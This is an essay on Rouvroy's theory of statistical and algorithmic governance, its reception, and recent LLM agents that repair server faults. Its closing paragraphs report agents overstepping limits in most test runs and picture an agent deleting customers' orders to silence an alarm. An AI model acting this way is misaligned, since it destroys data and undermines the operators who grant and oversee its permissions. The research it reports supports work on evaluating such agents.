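Rouvroy treats the virtual as what calculation cannot capture, and statistical governance as an attempt to leave nothing uncalculated. This makes them opposed almost by definition, but whether they are "incompatible" depends on what the word means, because an attempt can fail. Rouvroy states in the April 2011 article that radical uncertainty has always existed and always will, and Rouvroy and Berns write in their article that people keep their capacity for reflection. In *Harmony*, the novel that Savaedi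 and Alavi Nia discuss, everyone becomes predictable only when a virus ends human consciousness.

It is also doubtful that the organisations concerned want to abolish contingency. Insurers need it, because nobody would buy insurance against a certainty, and marketers hope that customers will want things they have never bought. Rouvroy and Berns observe that statistical government tolerates irregular and contradictory behaviour, which it can record and use to refine its norms. This fits badly with their statement in the same article that it aims to "eradicate the virtual". They could perhaps reconcile the two by saying that it uses past deviations as data to prepare for future ones.

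So if the chapter's conclusion is that statistical governance destroys a part of the person, the chapter asserts this more than it shows it. It is much more plausible that such a government only ignores this part and gives people fewer chances to use it. The newcomer, for example, can still become a nurse, but may have to do so in another town.

Rouvroy's conclusion covers government of this kind "through technological or other means", so it survives Ihde's complaint that autonomic computing does not exist. Rouvroy and Berns also admit that some of their devices were still prototypes. But this breadth makes the danger less new. Insurers were sorting people by risk long before anyone had thought of autonomic computing, so Rouvroy would need to show that automation makes the practice different in kind.

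### Agency as recalcitrance

The full title of Rouvroy's *Epilogue* (2011) describes human agency "as recalcitrance". Foucault had used the word in an essay on power, where he placed "the recalcitrance of the will and the intransigence of freedom" at the heart of every power relationship. Rouvroy and Berns explain it as meaning obstacle or resistance. In her April 2011 article, Rouvroy borrows the philosopher Boyan Manchev's idea that life itself is recalcitrant and resists any excessive attempt to organise it. She lists this recalcitrance beside Deleuze's virtual as another name for much the same thing.

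Rouvroy argues that the law leaves room for recalcitrance because it works through language. People can break a statute, for example by ignoring a speed limit on a sign, and then challenge it in court. If the judge finds the law unjust and says so publicly, the legislature may have to change it. Rouvroy wants to keep this slowness and ineffectiveness, which lawyers often treat as a defect that technology could cure.

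In March 1955, police in Montgomery, Alabama, arrested 15-year-old Claudette Colvin for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. She later became one of the plaintiffs in the lawsuit that ended segregation on the city's buses in 1956. If a ticket gate had predicted which passengers would refuse to move and stayed closed to them, Colvin might have thought the gate was broken, and there would have been no disturbance on the bus and no arrest.

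This suggests a better way to separate harmful pre-emption from the lock and the drug. The loss is greatest when the prevented act is one that a person might have defended in public, and when the person cannot find out that anyone prevented it. Rouvroy and Berns propose three "metarights" that would protect such acts:

- a right to forget and be forgotten, so that old records do not become a person's destiny
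- a right to disobey, which requires that disobedience remain physically possible
- a right to give an account of oneself, including in court

No statute contains these rights in this form, but Rouvroy and Berns argue that the law already presupposes the capacities behind them. A promise means something only because people can forget it, and obedience means something only because they could have disobeyed. One objection to the epilogue's title is that people who keep their promises are agents just as much as rebels are. The argument answers this objection because it bases agency on the ability to refuse.

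Failing to conform is still not enough for agency, because a faulty sensor also departs from the expected pattern, as does a driver whose arm jerks when a wasp flies into their eye. Colvin's refusal was different because she could say why she stayed in her seat. Of the three, the right to give an account therefore matters most for agency, and it is also the easiest to lose without noticing. In the later chapter, Rouvroy argues that government by profile bypasses recalcitrance because it never calls on people to account for themselves. For example, nobody asks the rejected tenant for their reasons for moving four times.

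Rouvroy and Berns wanted the political argument to start earlier, when the European Commission and its partners decide which observation technologies to develop. Industrial firms led the EU-funded research consortia in this field and were well placed to obtain rules that suited their products. The Commission had begun to favour consortia that included researchers from the humanities and social sciences, but Rouvroy and Berns were not sure that these researchers would still question the form of government built into the devices after joining the projects.

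## Reception and later use of the book's ideas, 2012 to 2026

Coeckelbergh reviewed the book in 2012 and welcomed it for joining two fields that he thought had too little contact. Analytic philosophy, the usual style in English-speaking universities, dominated such discussions. Most contributors drew instead on phenomenology, which starts from lived experience, or on French post-structuralism, and Coeckelbergh thought the book deserved attention for that alone.

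He was less satisfied with the dialogue itself. Law becomes central only in the third part of the book, and he found the exchange with legal philosophy underdeveloped. This is a fair comment on how much space law receives, though Hildebrandt's account of criminal liability and Rodotà's reading of the German ruling are detailed legal arguments. He also complained that the book covered too many concepts, such as identity, subjectivity, personhood and intentionality, and that the editors had done too little to connect them. This criticism is justified, since Durante would have the law attribute acts to traces while Brownsword gives rights to agents, and a lawyer could not adopt both proposals as they stand.

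The editors used "human agency" as the book's unifying concept. Coeckelbergh objected that the term comes mainly from English-language analytic philosophy and already carries a view of what people are, so it cannot be neutral for writers who reject that view. Rouvroy's epilogue, which takes up only the last six pages, partly answers the objection, because people can refuse an order and explain why without being the self-contained individuals of liberal theory.

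Coeckelbergh also wondered why anyone needed to discuss autonomic computing if a picture of a fly in a urinal raises the same problems and the technology is only the fantasy of a perhaps old-fashioned system administrator. The essays can answer the first objection, because a man can see the fly and aim elsewhere, while a driver whose car swerves by itself has no such chance. Whether the technology would become real was a question for engineers, and philosophers could not have settled it in 2011.

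### Data behaviourism

Rouvroy took her argument further in *The end(s) of critique* (2013), written for a sister volume with the same subtitle, edited by Hildebrandt and Katja de Vries. She uses the term "data behaviourism" for using data alone to predict what people will do, without considering their motives or what they say about themselves. The term recalls the behaviourist psychologists, who studied stimulus and response rather than the mind.

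The chapter asks whether critique is still possible under such a regime. Following Foucault, Rouvroy takes critique to mean questioning the categories themselves. A tenant who protests at a high-risk score still accepts the category, but one who asks why anybody should sort tenants by how often they have moved is practising critique. Rouvroy gives three reasons why this becomes hard:

- Profiles look like part of the world and not like somebody's description of it. Officials who invent a category have to defend it, but a pattern in data seems to have been there already, waiting for someone to find it.
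- Profiles escape the usual tests. An experiment can refute a hypothesis and a court can reject a charge, whereas a wrong prediction simply becomes new data for refining the system.
- Nobody has to appear in person or explain themselves, because profiling works with patterns made from fragments of many people's behaviour.

Rouvroy does not object to all uses of numbers. A school league table also reduces people's work to figures, but teachers and ministers can argue about what it should measure. She thinks this kind of benchmarking fits well with due process because it gives people a common scale that they can dispute.

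The chapter sets aside whether the predictions are valid. An example from a 2014 seminar with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler shows why more clearly than the chapter does. In *The Digital Regime of Truth*, Rouvroy and Stiegler (2016) imagine life insurers searching online forums for victims of domestic violence and charging them higher premiums. The victims may be more likely to die early, so the higher premiums could be accurate. They would still be unjust, because society ought to share that risk instead of charging the victims for it.

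Validity matters more than Rouvroy allows, though, because disproving a prediction is one of the best ways to contest it. Outsiders can test a profile this way, at least when they can get the records. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a higher-risk score. The company that produced the scores disputed this measure of fairness, and a long public argument followed about which measure was right.

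Rouvroy supports her earlier defence of the law's slowness with Jeremy Bentham's observation that every law is two laws. One forbids citizens to steal, and the other requires judges to punish thieves. Neither makes theft impossible, and a trial held afterwards requires people to put into words what they did and why. Her defence of delay needs a limit, since someone who spends a year in jail awaiting trial gains nothing from the delay. Her argument supports leaving time to object before a decision takes effect, which is compatible with quick courts.

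The chapter also addresses the possibility, raised in Routledge's description of the 2011 book, that people never had the kind of agency the law assumes. Rouvroy agrees that they did not, and sees nothing to be nostalgic about. For her, the autonomous legal subject is one of the law's "functional fictions", which lawyers have to presuppose because people become subjects partly by having to answer for themselves. On this view, machines do little harm by exposing the fiction, but institutions do harm when they stop asking people to account for themselves, because the fiction then no longer helps people become subjects.

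### From statistical to algorithmic government

The 2011 chapter used the term "statistical governance". In *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, Rouvroy and Berns (2013) explain why "statistical" no longer seemed the right word. Traditional statistics centred on the "average man", which the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet introduced in 1835. Officials could use this idea to say that a town had more thefts than normal. An online bookshop doesn't need a normal reader, because it can compare each customer with the few thousand whose purchases are most similar and revise the comparison after every sale. Rouvroy and Berns argue that this method makes the results look free of any norm, although they reproduce the norms already present in people's behaviour and make them harder to see.

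The break with statistics is smaller than the new name suggests. If a bookshop calculates that a customer has a 30 per cent chance of buying a novel, the figure is still an average over similar customers and may be quite wrong for this one. The more important change is that the comparison group is now so narrow and short-lived that its members cannot find each other. Rouvroy told the 2014 seminar that such customers may feel they belong to a community they have no way of meeting.

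In the same seminar, Rouvroy revised the claim in her 2011 chapter that statistical government aims at the "annihilation of contingency". By 2014 she thought the aim was to neutralise the harmful effects of uncertainty, not necessarily to eradicate it. One of her examples is an Amazon patent for dispatching goods before the customer has finalised the order. Customers can still change their minds, but their hesitation no longer delays the parcel. The revised claim fits insurers and marketers better and makes the threat to virtuality less total. Rouvroy now saw sources of recalcitrance in what digital records leave out, including the future and the projects that people in the past never carried out.

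Another of her examples is about the agency of the people who use predictions. Some judges receive a computed recommendation on whether to release a prisoner early. The law still gives these judges full discretion, but using it has become riskier, because a judge who releases someone against the recommendation takes personal responsibility if that person reoffends and can't cite the recommendation as a defence, as a judge who followed it could.

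Rouvroy published a new version of her 2011 chapter as *Mapping as governance in an Age of Autonomic Computing* (2018), in a collection on maps and politics, with the old title as the subtitle. The new abstract replaces "statistical governance" with a "statistical mapping" of the real, so that drawing the map is itself a way of governing. The outline is otherwise much the same and still includes virtuality, *différance* and Foucault's utopias. The abstract does not use the term "algorithmic governmentality".

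### Virtuality and agency in legal scholarship

In a 2016 book on ambient intelligence, the legal scholar Luiz Costa asked whether virtuality could help the law promote freedom. He treated algorithmic governmentality as a hypothesis about power and compared it with theories of surveillance. Surveillance usually implies watching a particular person, whereas profiling deals largely with "digital doubles", the records that stand in for individuals, rather than with the individuals themselves. Costa combined Rouvroy's idea with the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge a society by what its members are actually able to do and be. Privacy and data protection law would then protect personal information and also abilities that people have not yet used.

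One of Costa's cases is the smart meter, which can record a household's electricity use every fifteen minutes or less and send the readings to the supplier. The Dutch government first proposed to make these meters compulsory, with serious penalties for refusing, but dropped both ideas. Most households may never want to refuse a meter, but they keep the ability to do so, which is about as close as a statute can come to protecting virtuality. The capability approach makes Rouvroy's idea easier to apply because a legislator can ask which abilities a device removes, although the approach does not determine which of them are worth protecting.

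Hildebrandt moved away from the vocabulary of autonomic computing. In *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015), she wrote of "mindless agency", the agency of systems that anticipate people's behaviour and act on it without understanding anything. *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* (2016) defined data-driven agency as a kind of artificial intelligence that perceives its environment and acts on it by processing massive amounts of data. The definition covers search engines and advertising auctions as well as drones. Hildebrandt wrote that ambient intelligence had been "a vision rather than its actualisation", but that engineers were now building it. She thus avoided Ihde's complaint by choosing a term for things that already existed.

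Hildebrandt's main example is A/B testing. A shop's website might show 10,000 visitors a button reading "Buy now" and another 10,000 a button reading "Add to basket". If the first group makes 300 purchases and the second 360, the software gives everyone the second button and begins testing the typeface. No designer has to decide anything, and the visitors do not know they took part. She expected such testing to spread from websites to physical surroundings.

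This example also shows a weakness in Rouvroy's claim that the new kind of government ignores causes. An A/B test is a randomised experiment, so it shows fairly reliably that the wording of the button caused the extra purchases. The shop still does not know the visitors' reasons. A lawyer should care more about those reasons, because a contract rests on what the parties agreed to rather than what made them click.

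Hildebrandt argued that modern law depends on the printing press. Printed rules need interpretation, which people can dispute, but they can hardly dispute an adjustment they never noticed. Her remedy, "legal protection by design", would supplement written law by requiring the builders of such systems to let people see and challenge any mechanism that steers them. It would also help people whom Rodotà's remedy had left out because they do not know that there is a chip to silence.

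The meaning of "agency" has continued to change, as Coeckelbergh might have expected. In her 2025 reference article *Agency*, Krasmann defines it as the capacity to make a difference, which requires no consciousness or intention. Algorithms have agency in this sense, and presumably so do simple design features, such as the image of a fly in a urinal. Krasmann cites Rouvroy's 2013 chapter, but not the 2011 book, for the point that algorithms do not interpret meaning. Her definition is useful for describing how people and machines affect one another, but a criminal court could not use it, because the court has to find someone who can answer for the difference made.

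### Ihde's doubt after fifteen years

In 2011 Ihde doubted that autonomic computing would ever exist, partly because Herbert Simon's prediction that a computer would prove an important theorem by 1967 had failed. A computer did prove one in 1996, when a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. But this proof does not show that computers can look after themselves, and evidence for that has to come from how servers run in practice.

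In 2024 Zhiyang Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published *The Vision of Autonomic Computing: Can LLMs Make It a Reality?*, which takes the first part of its title from Kephart and Chess's paper. The researchers put agents built on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of parts of Sock Shop, a demonstration shopping website. They then created faults by replacing a working component with a broken one, using up a component's processor time or flooding it with traffic. An agent working alone judged correctly whether something was wrong in 74 per cent of checks, identified the cause in half the cases and fixed the fault in a quarter. When a manager agent assigned tasks to the others, the repair rate rose to 42 per cent.

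In one trial, the researchers told an agent to reduce a component's processor use, and it cut the component's allotted processor time, which stopped the component from working. Under the manager, the agents repaired the faulty component in all three runs but named the cause correctly in only one. The other two runs are a small, literal example of what Rouvroy had described as effective action without knowledge of causes.

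The 2024 agents also needed hand-written hints about Sock Shop. In *Enabling Autonomic Microservice Management through Self-Learning Agents* (2025), Yu, Yang and colleagues removed many of these hints and had the agents set themselves exercises, starting with harmless observation, and store what they learned. Each trial took under 30 minutes and cost less than 10 dollars. Despite the change of technology, *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, still sorts the research by the stages of IBM's control loop: monitoring, analysis, planning and execution.

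Later tests were harder. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 problems in live systems, with unrelated minor faults added as distractions. In one problem, a brief strain on the processors makes requests time out, and each request then retries up to 30 times, so the overload continues after the original cause has gone. Depending on the agent and the model, success rates ranged from 38.1 to 72.6 per cent for diagnosis and from 40.4 to 78.5 per cent for repair. Agents did well on faults in applications and much worse on faults in the operating system or hardware.

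In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 faults in realistic business software. A repair passed only if it held up under continuing traffic, stayed within the agent's permissions and left protected data intact. The best agent succeeded 64.3 per cent of the time. These tests differ too much from the Sock Shop trials to give a rate of progress, but agents in 2026 were clearly repairing harder faults more often.

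Companies now sell and use such agents. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, put one on general sale on 31 March 2026 (AWS 2026). Microsoft has a rival product and reports that more than 1,300 of these agents run on its own services and have mitigated over 35,000 incidents, saving engineers over 20,000 hours. That is a little over half an hour per incident, so most of the faults were probably routine.

In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, Malik (2026), an engineer at Microsoft's cloud network, describes agents that resolve over 90 per cent of well-understood network incidents without human involvement, in minutes instead of hours. People still handle unfamiliar failures. The system learns procedures by observing how engineers deal with incidents. It gains authority in stages, from advising to acting alone, and automatically loses it for any type of incident in which it fails too often.

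Ihde's statement that autonomic computing does not exist is therefore out of date for routine repairs, which were a large part of what IBM wanted. The full list of eight properties has still not been achieved. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services*, reviewed 39 studies and found that the language model usually proposes an action, while other components check it and keep the authority to carry it out. They also found little evidence from large systems in everyday use.

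The idea worked in the end, but not in the form Horn had pictured. He imagined something like a reflex, whereas these agents write out plans and hand hard cases to a person. They may even match the body better than IBM's own comparison did. Costa noted that physiologists no longer think the autonomic nervous system runs by itself, since the central nervous system influences it.

These agents again raise the question of who is responsible for what automated systems do to servers. They do not confirm Rodotà's fears about identity, because none of them adjusts anybody's home or guesses what a tenant wants. Fu and colleagues cite research by Ji and colleagues in which coding agents with vague instructions overstepped a limit on what they should do in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs. The *Incident-Arena* tests guard against shortcuts such as clearing a backlog by emptying the queue. At the online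 shop with the four servers, an agent that took this shortcut might silence the alarm by deleting several hundred customers' orders, though nobody had told it to delete anything. The customers could hold the shop to its contracts, but the shop would still have to work out whether the fault lay with the administrator, the agent's supplier or the company that trained the model. Malik writes that technical mechanisms alone do not fully settle such questions of accountability, and that organisations have to decide who owns an agent's decisions.
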